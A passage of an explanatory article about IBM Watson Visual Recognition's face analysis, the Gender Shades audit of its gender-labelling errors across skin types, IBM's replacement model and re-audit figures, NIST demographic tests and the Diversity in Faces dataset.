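# IBM Watson Visual Recognition, the Gender Shades audit and IBM's 2020 exit from facial recognition

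## What Watson Visual Recognition did and how it analysed faces

Watson Visual Recognition was an IBM cloud service that labelled what was in pictures and, for some years, estimated the age and gender of the people in them. In April 2017 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well it told women from men. Their 2018 paper, *Gender Shades*, reported that it mislabelled about one in three darker-skinned women and almost no lighter-skinned men. IBM replaced the face model in 2018, released a dataset of about a million annotated face pictures in 2019, and told the US Congress in June 2020 that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition or analysis software. IBM supported the rest of the service for existing customers until 1 December 2021, more than a year after the face model ended.

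### A vision service for developers

An API (application programming interface) lets a developer's program send data to a service and get a result back. With a cloud vision API, the program sends a picture, and a model on the vendor's computers analyses it. The developer needs an account, a key that identifies the account and a few lines of code, but no training data or knowledge of machine learning. Many products relied on the same IBM model, so an error in it could appear in all of them, and IBM could change the model for every customer at once.

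IBM sold the service through Bluemix, its cloud platform at the time. *IBM announces new and advanced Watson APIs on the cloud* (Gugliocciello, 2016) put the Watson platform's users at more than 80,000 "developers, students, entrepreneurs and tech enthusiasts". That figure covers some thirty Watson services, most of which had nothing to do with pictures, so it is only a loose upper bound on the number of people who used Visual Recognition. The best guide to the uses IBM had in mind is *Building Cognitive Applications with IBM Watson Services* (Elhassouny, Le and colleagues, 2017), a developers' handbook that IBM published in its Redbooks series in May 2017. It suggests using the service to check the position of products on an assembly line, sort insurance claims by their photographs, track a company's logo on social media and find a shop that stocks an outfit. It also suggests facial recognition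 for public safety, which the service was poorly equipped to provide.

The main component was a general classifier. It took a picture and returned labels from a set of thousands, which covered subjects such as animals, plants, vehicles, buildings, clothing and colours. Each label came with a confidence score from 0 to 1. According to IBM's API reference, the classifier dropped labels that scored below 0.5 unless the developer set another threshold. Some labels also came with a path from broad to narrow categories, such as from fruit to apple to Granny Smith.

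ASSIST Software ran four photographs of road signs through the general classifier in its *Visual Recognition Tutorial with IBM Watson and Python* (2018). The labels for a give-way sign included "no-parking zone" (0.71), "road" (0.66) and "gray color" (0.71). For a no-waiting sign in front of a building, the top object label was "building" (0.76), with "movie theater" at 0.59. Most of these labels are fair descriptions of a street scene, but none identifies the sign.

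Separate specialised models gave finer labels for food, flagged pictures that might be pornographic, and read text in photographs of ordinary scenes. For anything else, customers could train a custom classifier on their own pictures. They uploaded a compressed file of positive examples for each class and could add a file of negative examples that showed none of the classes. IBM required at least two files, with ten or more pictures in each. The Redbook's example has positive files for beagles, huskies and golden retrievers, and a negative file of cats. The resulting classifier gives each breed a separate score and has no class for cats, because the cat pictures are used only to train it on what lies outside the three classes.

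ASSIST Software did the same with four types of road sign, and the new classifier then labelled all four photographs correctly, with scores between 0.902 and 0.905. Four photographs are too few to measure accuracy, and the tutorial does not specify whether the training files included them. The example still shows why customers wanted the feature. Customers chose the classes and examples for a custom classifier, while IBM chose both for the face model.

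### Where the face model came from

The face functions originated outside IBM, at AlchemyAPI, a Denver company known for text analysis. In May 2014 AlchemyAPI launched AlchemyVision, which returned up to twenty keywords for a picture, and announced that face recognition would follow. The company's founder, Elliot Turner, told BigDATAwire (2014) that the system relied on deep neural networks and continual crawling of the web.

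The face service arrived that October. McNulty (2014) reported in *AlchemyAPI Rolls Out Next Generation of Face Detection Which Can Identify Celebrities* that it returned the position, age and gender of each face, and a name if the face belonged to one of 60,000 celebrities. AlchemyAPI had built the celebrity collection automatically. It crawled the web once to list well-known names, then again to find pictures for each name and separate people who shared one. McNulty calls the approach unsupervised, presumably because nobody labelled the pictures by hand; the names the crawler found with them served as labels.

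Turner said at the time that he was not looking for a buyer. Five months later, on 4 March 2015, IBM acquired AlchemyAPI for an undisclosed price, as The Next Web reported in *IBM acquires AlchemyAPI to power up Watson’s deep learning skills* (2015). In its announcement, reproduced in Insurance-Canada.ca's *IBM Acquires AlchemyAPI, Enhancing Watson’s Deep Learning Capabilities* (2015), IBM said it planned to build AlchemyAPI's deep learning into the core of Watson and to widen its range of APIs, including those for visual recognition.

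IBM also had its own image services. The developer site DevX listed the first version of Visual Recognition among five new Watson beta services. In September 2015 IBM introduced Watson Visual Insights, which companies could use to learn about their customers from photographs on social networks (SiliconANGLE, 2015). A revised Visual Recognition beta, released on 24 February 2016, added the custom classifiers.

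Visual Recognition left beta with an interface version dated 20 May 2016. Heidloff, in *Recognizing Text in Images with Watson's Visual Recognition API*, describes the finished service as a combination of the old beta, the Alchemy functions and Visual Insights. This is a personal blog post, but the services' outputs support its account. AlchemyAPI's face service in 2014 and Watson's face method in the 2017 Redbook both returned position, age, gender and celebrity name. IBM then retired the AlchemyAPI brand. The March 2017 notice, *Retirement of AlchemyAPI service* (Devarajan, 2017), names only news and language analysis as AlchemyAPI's main functions, which is consistent with the image functions having already moved. None of these sources establishes whether IBM had retrained the face model by the time of the audit.

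### One call to the face method

The face method, detect_faces, worked separately from the general classifier. The developer's program sent it a picture, as a file or a web address, along with the account's key. The Redbook gives a size limit of 2 megabytes, which IBM later raised to 10. IBM recommended pictures of at least 32 by 32 pixels and noted that the service tended to do better at 224 by 224 or larger.

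The service then looked for faces. For each one it found, it returned a bounding box, the rectangle of pixels enclosing the face. If it missed a face, that person did not appear in the result. The model gave each box an estimated age range and a gender label, both with a confidence score. Until April 2018, it also added a name if it recognised the person.

The response came back as JSON, a plain-text format that programs can read easily. The Redbook's worked example uses a photograph of Barack Obama. For a photograph of him the service returned values like these, here in shortened form and with rounded scores:

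```
"face_location": { "left": 256, "top": 64, "width": 92, "height": 159 }
"age":           { "min": 35, "max": 44, "score": 0.447 }
"gender":        { "gender": "MALE", "score": 0.996 }
"identity":      { "name": "Barack Obama", "score": 0.971 }
```

The first line gives the face's position, 256 pixels from the left edge of the picture and 64 from the top. The model's confidence score was very high for gender and much lower for age. The estimated age range is too low if the picture dates from Obama's presidency, because he was already 47 when he took office.

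IBM's reference states only that a higher score indicates greater confidence in the estimate, so a score of 0.996 does not necessarily mean that the estimate is right 996 times in 1,000. Finding out whether faces with a score of 0.9 were labelled correctly nine times in ten would require checking many labels against the truth, and the answer could differ between groups of people.

The gender field held one of two labels, MALE or FEMALE. On MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* page, Buolamwini points out that none of the companies she tested had documented whether such labels referred to gender identity or biological sex. A model of this kind can use only a face's appearance in a photograph, so the label is a guess at how other people would perceive the person's gender.

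The detect_faces method returned even doubtful guesses. Unlike the general classifier, it had no threshold that developers could adjust. They could write their own rule, such as ignoring any gender label with a score under 0.9, but errors with higher scores would still get through.

The method was also easy to run at scale. One of the Redbook's sample programs takes a video, sends every fortieth frame to the service, because neighbouring frames are almost identical, and displays the result beside the picture. Elhassouny and colleagues show how to switch the program from labelling objects to detecting faces by changing two lines of code, and to feed it from a live camera.

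### Detection, analysis and recognition

Newspapers tend to call all of this facial recognition. The term covers several tasks that differ in what they reveal about a person, and Watson performed only some of them. Buolamwini separates the tasks by the question that each one answers:

| Task | Question | Did Watson Visual Recognition do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Face detection | Is there a face, and where? | Yes |
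| Facial analysis | What kind of face is it? | Yes: age range and gender |
| Verification | Is this the same person as in one stored picture? | No |
| Identification | Who in a collection of people is this? | For celebrities only, until 2 April 2018 |

Facial recognition in the strict sense means verification and identification, which both tie a face to an identity. Verification compares one face with one other, as when Face ID unlocks an iPhone. Identification compares one face with a whole gallery, as in a police search for a suspect. Facial analysis does not tie a face to an identity, so a shop can use it to count visitors by age and gender without learning who they are.

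Watson identified people in the identity field, which held a name, a confidence score and a position in a hierarchy of categories. For Obama, those categories included politicians and Democrats. This was one-to-many identification against a gallery that IBM controlled, and customers had no documented way to add people to it. IBM removed the field on 2 April 2018, leaving the method to return only the box, the age range and the gender label.

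IBM's reference from after that date includes the sentence "The Detect faces method does not support general biometric facial recognition." That is accurate, and the word "general" matters because the method had supported a restricted kind until then. The Redbook's wording had been much less careful. Its entry on public safety proposes real-time analysis of video streams with "facial recognition and automated licence-plate reading", and a search for a suspect's model of car in any part of the country under surveillance. The passage is better evidence of the market IBM hoped to reach than of what the software could do. A police force that bought the service because of it could have found faces in its footage and sorted them by apparent age and gender, but could not have used IBM's method to search for a suspect's face.

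The 2017 audit covered only one part of facial analysis, the gender label. An error in that label puts incorrect information about someone into a product, and usually neither that person nor the developer would have known. It does not match an innocent person to a criminal record, as a false identification might.

### What IBM left undocumented

Neither the Redbook nor the later API reference states which pictures IBM used to train the face model, how many there were or whom they showed, so developers had little basis for judging the model before building on it. IBM wrote only that the service used deep learning and that the face model was built in, so customers didn't need to train it. AlchemyAPI's 2014 remarks about crawling the web come closest to describing the data, but they concern an earlier product.

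IBM also did not document where it set the decision threshold or what it had weighed in setting it. A gender classifier typically computes one number for each face, such as a score for how male it looks, and assigns the label MALE above a certain threshold and FEMALE below it. Raising the threshold makes the model mistake fewer women for men but more men for women, and lowering it does the reverse. A threshold that balances the two errors for one population may not balance them for another whose faces score differently. Customers saw only the winning label and its score, so they could not move the threshold themselves, except by overriding the model's answer in their own code.

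The Redbook promises "highly accurate results without training" from the service's built-in classes but gives no accuracy figure. It cites no result for the face model on any public benchmark, a shared set of test pictures with known answers that outsiders can use to compare systems. It also does not break accuracy down by sex, age or skin colour. A customer who wanted to know whether the gender label worked equally well for different groups would have had to collect several hundred faces, label them and run them through the API.

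## How the Gender Shades audit measured IBM's errors

Buolamwini and Gebru collected 1,270 faces, labelled each one by gender and skin type, and ran them through Watson and two competing services. The project grew out of an art installation Buolamwini worked on as a graduate student, which used commercial software to track people's heads. According to MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems* (2018), her team had to demonstrate it with a lighter-skinned member because the software was unreliable on darker-skinned people. Buolamwini, who is Black, then tried her own picture on four face-analysis demos. On the MIT Media Lab project page, she recalls that two found no face and the other two took her for a man. She needed a larger group of faces to find out whether these results had to do with her particular features.

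### Why earlier benchmarks hid the problem

A benchmark score is an average, so a group with few faces in the test set has little effect on it. Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test set of celebrity photographs, was by one estimate 77.5% male and 83.5% White. One face recognition system scored 97.35% on it, but that average could hide poor results for groups with few faces in the set.

The way researchers built these benchmarks made the imbalance worse. Most started by running face-detection software on a large collection of pictures. If the software missed darker faces, they were left out of the benchmark, and testing on that benchmark could not reveal the omission.

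Buolamwini and Gebru examined two face datasets that looked more promising. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had released IJB-A in 2015. Its makers wanted geographic diversity and chose the pictures without a face detector. Adience, from 2014, was a benchmark for gender and age classification. One of the two authors assigned a skin type to one picture of each person, 500 people in IJB-A and 2,194 in Adience. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of IJB-A (22 people) and 7.4% of Adience.

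### Building the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark

They therefore built their own test set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark (PPB), from official portraits of members of parliament. Governments publish these portraits under permissive licences, and the sitters are public figures. To get roughly equal numbers of women and men, the researchers picked countries from a ranking of parliaments by their share of women. Rwanda ranked first in the world, and Senegal and South Africa were the next-highest African countries. Iceland, Finland and Sweden ranked near the top and supplied lighter-skinned faces. South Africa contributed the most portraits (437), followed by Sweden (349), Finland (197), Senegal (149), Rwanda (75) and Iceland (63).

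Gender Shades classified skin type using the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists developed to assess how easily skin burns in the sun. The scale has six types, from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). Three annotators, including the authors, labelled the portraits, and a surgical dermatologist then gave the definitive skin types. The audit counts types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. A dermatologist would normally use a questionnaire and an instrument that measures light reflected from the skin, and a label based on a photograph can easily be off by one type. An error of one type affects the audit's grouping only at the boundary between III and IV. The scale is also coarse, since three of its six types cover people whom others would perceive as White.

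Gender Shades grouped faces by skin type rather than race. People whom Americans would call Black have a wide range of skin tones, so a benchmark could include many Black people and still contain few dark faces. Racial categories also differ between countries and change over time. Skin type is visible in the picture, and it matters to cameras because their default settings expose lighter skin better. However, a skin-type label carries no information about face shape or hairstyle, which turned out to matter a good deal.

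The annotators labelled each politician's gender based on name, title, form of address and appearance, so the labels record whether other people perceive the politician as a woman or a man. Buolamwini and Gebru used only two labels because all three services returned only two, and they described this view of gender as reductionist. Their audit cannot show how often Watson mislabelled transgender people, or count its errors on non-binary people, for whom either label would have been wrong.

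### The results

Buolamwini and Gebru ran the tests in April and May 2017. They chose IBM and Microsoft for their market share and public demonstrations of face analysis. They added Face++, a Chinese company, because earlier research had found that face recognition systems from Asia and from the West each did better on faces from their own region. PPB includes no Asian country, so it was a poor test of that idea. The researchers could not inspect the models' internals, so they submitted the portraits and compared the returned labels with their own.

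The error rates below are theirs. The numbers of faces and errors are approximate and follow from the percentages they published.

| Group | Faces | IBM error rate | IBM errors | Microsoft error rate | Face++ error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker women | 271 | 34.7% | 94 | 20.8% | 34.5% |
| Darker men | 318 | 12.0% | 38 | 6.0% | 0.7% |
| Lighter women | 296 | 7.1% | 21 | 1.7% | 6.0% |
| Lighter men | 385 | 0.3% | 1 | 0.0% | 0.8% |
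| Everyone | 1,270 | 12.1% | 154 | 6.3% | 10.0% |

IBM had the highest overall error rate and the widest error gap, at 34.4 percentage points. Microsoft had the lowest overall error rate, but it made 56 errors on darker-skinned women and about five on all lighter-skinned faces. Face++ almost never mistook men of any skin type for women, but its error rate on darker-skinned women was nearly as high as IBM's.

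For women with the darkest skin, type VI, two of the three services had error rates of 46.5% and 46.8%, MIT News reported, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. On the project page, Buolamwini describes some of the results as "only a little over 30 percent correct", but that swaps the correct and incorrect shares, since Watson labelled about 65% of darker women correctly.

Measuring errors by gender or skin tone alone would have hidden much of the disparity. IBM's error rate was 20.3% for all women and 22.4% for all darker faces, both well below its rate for darker women. Darker women made up 21% of the faces but accounted for 61% of IBM's errors.

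The same arithmetic shows how an older benchmark could have made Watson look respectable. IJB-A consisted of 4.4% darker women, 16.0% darker men, 20.2% lighter women and 59.4% lighter men. Applying IBM's four error rates to that mix gives

0.044 × 34.7% + 0.160 × 12.0% + 0.202 × 7.1% + 0.594 × 0.3% ≈ 5.1%.

The same classifier's overall error rate falls by more than half on IJB-A's mix of faces. Even if it had mislabelled every darker woman, it would still have been right about 92% of the time on that mix.

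Moving the threshold between Watson's two labels to close the gap would have reduced errors for darker women only by increasing them for darker men, whom Watson already mislabelled far more often than lighter men. At the threshold IBM had chosen, both kinds of error were more common among darker faces, so the model was worse at telling women from men among darker faces than among lighter ones.

Watson's confidence scores gave some indication of its errors. They were close to 1 for lighter-skinned faces and ranged from roughly 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women. A rule that discarded low scores would therefore have left more darker-skinned women without a label.

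### Two columns with the wrong names

The paper's main results table includes columns headed PPV and TPR, which have confused some later readers. PPV (positive predictive value), also called precision, is the proportion of faces labelled female by the service that were women's. TPR (true positive rate), also called recall, is the proportion of women's faces that the service labelled female. Readers can use the counts for IBM to tell the two measures apart.

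| | Labelled female | Labelled male | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 452 | 115 | 567 |
| Men | 39 | 664 | 703 |
| Total | 491 | 779 | 1,270 |

Recall for women is 452 out of 567, or 79.7%. Precision for the female label is 452 out of 491, or 92.1%. Gender Shades prints 79.7% under PPV (precision) and 92.1% under TPR (recall), so the two names are swapped. The figures for men and for each skin-type group are consistent with the same swap.

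The headline error rates are correct despite this mistake. Gender Shades calculated them by subtracting its "PPV" from 100%, and because that column actually holds recall, they give the share of each group that the service mislabelled. But the paper is wrong to say that IBM's false positive rate was about twice as high for women as for men. On the usual definition, the rate was 5.5% for the female label (men labelled female) and 20.3% for the male label (women labelled male).

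The totals also show that Watson overused the label "male", giving it to 779 faces when the set contained 703 men. The statistics text *Are positive predictive values (PPV) a good criterion?* notes the same tendency in all three services, most of all in Face++. This tendency would have made precision a misleading headline measure, because a service that rarely labels a face "female" will usually be right when it does, however many women it misses.

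### How far the numbers can be trusted

With 271 darker women in the set, the 95% confidence interval for IBM's 34.7% error rate on that group runs from roughly 29% to 40%. For lighter men, one error in 385 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. The gap between the groups is far too large to be explained by sampling error, though smaller differences, such as the one between IBM and Face++ on darker women, could be due to chance.

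Those intervals treat the portraits as a random sample, which they are not. They show members of parliament, who are adults in formal dress looking into the camera under decent lighting. Buolamwini and Gebru considered this an easy test and expected higher error rates on everyday photographs, which seems likely, but they did not test it. The results also do not cover people from most of the world, including nearly all of Asia and the Americas.

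A more serious objection concerns the pictures themselves. The European portraits tended to be sharper, and those from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting. About 97% of the darker faces came from Africa and 87% of the lighter ones from the Nordic countries, so Watson might have been reacting to the photography. The authors checked this with the South African portraits, which had good resolution, the most consistent pose and lighting, and a wide range of skin types. Watson still mislabelled 33.1% of the darker women there, compared with 5.7% of darker men, 1.6% of lighter men and no lighter women. (There were only about 27 lighter women, so the zero is weak evidence.)

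Subtracting the South African counts from the totals leads to a more mixed conclusion than the one in "Gender Shades". Outside South Africa, Watson mislabelled about 37% of darker women, close to the South African figure. For darker men the rate was about 21%, nearly four times as high as in South Africa. Photography, or something else that differed between the countries, may therefore explain much of IBM's error rate for darker men, but it explains little of the rate for darker women.

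### Whether skin colour caused the errors

An audit like this can show that a group gets worse results without showing why. Buolamwini and Gebru wrote that darker skin alone might not be responsible, and that it might be correlated with face shapes or gendered styles of appearance that were rare in the training data. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) attributes to them the stronger conjecture that performance changes with gender and skin colour when all else is equal. Their own wording was more careful, and PPB could not have shown whether skin colour itself was the cause, because its darker and lighter faces differ in many other ways.

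In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, IBM researchers Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) altered the skin tone in portraits without changing the rest of the face. The terms of use kept them from using PPB, so they made a close copy by gathering and labelling 1,204 portraits themselves. They tested the Watson model available in August 2018, after IBM had replaced the audited model.

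The researchers encoded pictures in a way that separates brightness from colour. Nearly all the difference between lighter and darker skin lay in the brightness, so they could lighten or darken a face by adjusting that one value. They did this in two ways, a simple shift and a slower method that produced more realistic pictures. Lightening the faces of 212 darker women corrected the label for five with the first method and nine with the second. Darkening the faces of 296 lighter women produced no new errors with the first method and two with the second.

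Muthukumar and colleagues next tested whether hair length explained Watson's lower accuracy on darker women. Watson labelled 92% of long-haired darker women correctly but only 75% of those with short hair, and 72% of the darker women had short hair, compared with 46% of the lighter women. When the researchers cropped the pictures to the face and trained new classifiers on features extracted from them, the gap remained. With features from IBM's own software, accuracy was about 66% for darker women, 80% for lighter women and over 90% for men. Hair length therefore cannot fully explain the gap, though Watson may still have used it.

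The researchers then examined the remaining factor, the face itself. They looked for the smallest parts of a picture that were enough to produce the label "female", and found that lips, eyes, cheeks and make-up mattered. This is the least secure part of the study, because Watson may have relied on different cues from the classifier they analysed. Although they worked for IBM, they could not inspect Watson's model, so they used a simpler one that they had trained on celebrity photographs.

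The brightness experiment is better evidence because it used Watson directly, but it is narrow. Brightening a finished photograph does not restore detail lost to bad exposure. The experiment also does not test whether training the model on more images of darker-skinned women would have changed the results. A model can fail on a group because its training data included too few faces like theirs, even if changing the skin tone in any one picture makes no difference. The finding undermines the idea that Watson reacted to dark pixels, but the audit's result stands, because labelling a darker-skinned woman male is an error whichever feature caused it.

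In *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, announced that it would no longer distribute PPB because the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, now protects many of the portraits. It promised to release the services' original answers instead, which researchers can use to recheck the 2017 figures but not to test a new model on the same faces.

### Gender labels and face matching

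The audit tested only gender labels, so it could not measure errors in facial recognition. Measuring those errors requires pairs of photos: two of the same person, to test whether the software misses a match, and two of different people, to test whether it reports a false one. PPB has only one portrait of each politician, so it contains no same-person pairs. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) treats errors in gender classification and facial recognition as separate lines of research, and a high rate of one does not establish a high rate of the other.

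The main evidence on recognition comes from NIST. In December 2019 NIST published tests of 189 algorithms from 99 developers, using 18.27 million pictures of 8.49 million people from US government databases. In one-to-one matching, many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times more false positives for Asian and African American faces than for White ones. A false positive means the software mistakes two different people for the same person. Some algorithms from Asian countries showed no such large gap between Asian and White faces. In one-to-many searches of 1.6 million FBI mugshots, African American women had the highest rates of false positives, errors that can lead police to an innocent person.

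The results varied widely between algorithms, and those with the smallest differences in one-to-many search were also among the most accurate. The study's lead author, Patrick Grother, suggested that more diverse training data might help but stressed that his team had not investigated causes. NIST tests algorithms that developers submit, not finished commercial products, so these figures cannot be used as measurements of Watson.

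NIST has continued the tests and distinguishes two problems on its *FRTE Demographics* page, whose tables date from March 2025. Missed matches depend heavily on picture quality and can occur, for instance, when a camera underexposes dark skin. False matches between different people occur even with excellent photographs, and having too few training pictures of a group can contribute to them. Better cameras would therefore reduce missed matches far more than false matches.

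NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, gives an example from one-to-many search in which one algorithm's false positive rate was about 19 times higher for West African women than for East European women, and about 200 times higher for East Asian women. Part of that contrast arises because the database contained 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women, and a larger group offers more chances of a false match. If false matches mostly occur within a person's own group, a rough correction for group size changes the ratios to about 50 for West African women and 60 for East Asian women.

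Facial recognition has become much more accurate since 2019, but differences between demographic groups persist. Grother (2026) reported in *Face Recognition*, a June presentation, that false match rates still varied with demographics for most algorithms submitted to NIST's one-to-one tests. In his example, an algorithm from 2023 wrongly matched about one in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, and one in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65.

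NIST also tests age estimation, which was one of Watson's tasks. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported in May 2026 that average errors and differences between demographic groups were both falling among the newest algorithms.

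## How IBM changed the model and built the Diversity in Faces dataset

Before publishing their results, Buolamwini and Gebru privately sent each of the three companies a copy of the paper that named none of them. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019), a retest of the same services, dates this to 19 December 2017, while the MIT Media Lab project page gives 22 December. Security researchers follow a similar procedure when they find a software flaw, telling the maker first and allowing time for a repair. The New York Times reported the results on 9 February 2018.

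### IBM's reply and the new model

IBM replied that it had spent nine months working on a more accurate face model with different training data and would release it within weeks. Ruchir Puri, the chief architect of Watson, told MIT News that the new model had "half a million images with balanced types" and a different, more robust neural network. IBM changed the data and the network together and did not publish the make-up of the new training set, so outsiders cannot tell which change helped more.

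The release date is uncertain. Raji and Buolamwini date the new version's release to 66 days after the disclosure, which would be late February 2018. IBM's documentation dates the enhanced Face model to 2 April, the same day the service stopped naming celebrities. The earlier date may refer to an announcement. MacSurfer's *Facial recognition software is biased towards white men, researcher finds*, updated on 15 February, quotes a blog post in which Puri still called the service "upcoming".

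### Why IBM reported 3.46% and the re-audit 16.97%

IBM tested the new model on its own collection of parliamentarians' portraits and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women. The company called this "a nearly tenfold increase in accuracy", as quoted in Quartz's *If you're a darker-skinned woman, the best facial recognition software frequently thinks*. The tenfold change was in the error rate, which fell from 34.7%, while accuracy rose from about 65% to 97%.

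On 21 August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini ran the PPB portraits through Watson again and measured an error rate of 16.97% for the same group. They traced the difference mainly to confidence scores. IBM had counted only labels returned with a confidence above 99%, while the audit and the re-audit counted every label.

A filter of this kind changes both halves of the fraction:

error rate = wrong labels above the threshold ÷ all labels above the threshold.

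If wrong labels tend to have lower scores than right ones, the filter removes a larger share of the wrong ones, so the error rate falls even though the model has not changed. The filter also leaves some faces without a label. Raji and Buolamwini do not report how many faces IBM's filter excluded, but the two error rates give a rough minimum. The first row below follows from the re-audit, and the other two show hypothetical filters that would each lower the error rate to about IBM's figure.

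| Darker women in PPB | Labels kept | Wrong labels | Error rate | Faces excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 271 | 46 | 17.0% | 0% |
| Filter removes only wrong labels | 233 | 8 | 3.4% | 14% |
| Filter also removes a quarter of the right labels | 175 | 6 | 3.4% | 35% |

A filter that removed only wrong answers would still have had to exclude about one in seven darker-skinned women. Real filters also remove some right answers, so the share excluded was probably higher. This estimate assumes that IBM's portraits were about as hard to classify as those in PPB and that the model did not change between the two tests.

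Reporting a filtered error rate is reasonable if the share of excluded faces is reported with it. A customer who can leave doubtful faces unlabelled, or pass them to a person, needs both numbers. But Watson did not apply this filter itself, so a developer who used its labels without filtering them would have had the higher error rate.

Muthukumar and colleagues at IBM also tested the August 2018 model, using portraits they had collected themselves. Their hair-length results work out to an error rate of about 20% for darker women, which supports the re-audit's figure.

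### How far the gap closed

The re-audit added Amazon and Kairos, a small face recognition company, to the companies tested in the 2017 audit. The error gap is the difference, in percentage points, between a service's error rates for its worst-served and best-served groups. The overall error rates for IBM, Microsoft and Face++ are approximate because they come from subtracting the published improvements from the 2017 figures.

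| Company | New version after disclosure | Error gap, May 2017 | Error gap, August 2018 | Overall error rate, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 66 days | 34.4 | 16.71 | 4.4% |
| Microsoft | 189 days | 20.8 | 1.52 | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 190 days | 33.7 | 3.6 | 1.6% |
| Kairos | – | not measured | 22.5 | 6.6% |
| Amazon | – | not measured | 31.37 | 8.66% |

IBM released its new version first and ended up with by far the widest gap of the three companies. Its errors on darker women fell from 94 to 46, while its errors on everyone else fell much more in proportion, from about 60 to about 10 among 999 faces. Darker women accounted for roughly four-fifths of Watson's remaining errors, up from three-fifths in 2017.

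IBM was still making a broader claim in June 2018, when Mojsilovic and Smith (2018) wrote in *IBM to release world's largest facial analytics dataset* of "a nearly ten-fold decrease in error-rate for facial analysis". They did not restrict the claim to darker women or mention a confidence threshold. Two months later, the error rate on PPB was a little over a third of its 2017 level overall and about half of its 2017 level for darker women.

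Microsoft's new model mislabelled only about 1.5% of the darker-skinned women in the same portraits, so the pictures contained enough information for a classifier to get nearly all of them right. Poor lighting or resolution may have made the task harder, but neither made an error rate near 17% unavoidable.

Amazon disputed its figures. Amazon's Matt Wood told VentureBeat that the company had found no false matches at a 99% confidence threshold, using parliamentary portraits and a collection of a million other images. That test concerned face matching, so it does not refute the finding that Amazon's gender classifier mislabelled 31% of darker-skinned women.

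### Did the audit cause the repair?

Raji and Buolamwini argue that naming the companies pushed them to act. All three released new versions within about seven months, and each improved most on darker-skinned women, the group the audit had singled out. Naming several competitors at once may have added to the pressure, because none would want to be the last to fix the problem.

IBM's timeline fits this account less well than Microsoft's or Face++'s. IBM's claimed start date, nine months before its reply, was about May 2017, when the audit's tests were finishing and more than half a year before IBM saw the results. Puri told MIT News that the model "isn't specifically a response to her paper", but said IBM had set out to address Buolamwini's questions and her benchmark. IBM had an obvious reason to describe a repair as already under way, but 66 days would have been a short time to assemble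 half a million balanced images, train a new network and test it, so the claim of an earlier start is plausible.

The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence than it appears. In August 2018, both had overall error rates closer to the audited companies' 2017 rates than to those companies' rates after their updates. But nobody had tested either service on PPB in 2017, so Amazon might have improved just as much from a worse starting point, or not at all. Kairos is also an odd choice for a company the audit did not influence, because Raji and Buolamwini picked it partly for its public response to Gender Shades. A fair test would have required measuring all five services before and after publication.

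Overfitting is another possibility. A company could tune its model to do well on PPB without improving it much on other faces. No company had a copy of the benchmark between the two audits, but the 2018 paper describes it in enough detail for anyone to rebuild it, and IBM built a similar set. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge the problem and propose testing on a separate balanced dataset. The worry applies more to Microsoft and Face++, which had very low error rates on PPB, than to IBM, whose error rates were higher.

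On this evidence, the audit probably did not prompt IBM to start work on a new model, but it did change how IBM tested the model. The company built a test set of parliamentarians' faces and published an error rate for darker-skinned women, which its earlier documentation had not included.

### The datasets IBM promised

IBM attributed the original problem largely to data and in June 2018 promised to help the whole industry address it. Mojsilovic and Smith announced two datasets for that autumn. The larger, for training, would contain more than a million images labelled with both attributes and identities, and IBM would use Flickr location tags to balance the countries they came from. The smaller, for testing finished systems, would contain 36,000 faces "equally distributed across all ethnicities, genders, and ages".

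The plan for the larger set soon looked different. A day later, Sloane (2018), in *IBM Helps Eliminate Bias in Facial Recognition*, quoted a version of the announcement that promised "annotations" to help people understand bias, while the other version promised a training set with identities. IBM released Diversity in Faces (DiF) in January 2019, with annotations for about 970,000 faces and no identities. Merler, Ratha and colleagues (2019) also state in *Diversity in Faces*, the paper describing the dataset, that they did not use location tags to choose the pictures.

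It is unclear whether IBM ever released the 36,000-face set to the public. Merler and colleagues do not mention it. They concluded that they could not build a balanced dataset until they had settled what balance meant and how to measure it, which is a reason to doubt that anyone could have built the 36,000-face set as advertised. DiF was their attempt to settle those two questions. It came out after the new Watson model, so it cannot explain the improvement that the re-audit measured.

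### How IBM chose and measured the faces

The pictures came from YFCC-100M, a list of about 100 million photographs and videos that users had uploaded to the photo-sharing site Flickr. Merler and colleagues checked that each photograph's link still worked and downloaded the picture only if it had a Creative Commons licence, which lets others reuse a work under stated conditions. They then used a neural network to find faces, and discarded black-and-white and blurred pictures, faces smaller than 50 by 50 pixels, faces with less than 30 pixels between the eyes, and faces turned well away from the camera.

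IBM's researchers did not select for age, sex or skin colour, and they expected DiF to reflect the mix of people Flickr's users had photographed. Because their method relied on a face detector, it could also leave out darker faces in the same way the older benchmarks did.

The team described each face with ten "coding schemes", which together produce 47 numbers.

| Scheme | What it records | Numbers |
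|---|---|---|
| Craniofacial distances | Mostly vertical distances, such as the height of the upper lip | 8 |
| Craniofacial areas | Heights and widths of larger regions, such as the nose | 12 |
| Craniofacial ratios | Proportions, such as face height to face width | 8 |
| Facial symmetry | How closely the two halves of the face match | 2 |
| Facial contrast | How lips, eyes and eyebrows differ from the skin around them | 9 |
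| Skin colour | A single angle, from dark to light | 1 |
| Predicted age | A neural network's estimate | 1 |
| Predicted gender | A neural network's score from 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Human annotation | Age and gender as judged by people | 2 |
| Pose and resolution | Tilt of the head, distance between the eyes, size of the face | 3 |

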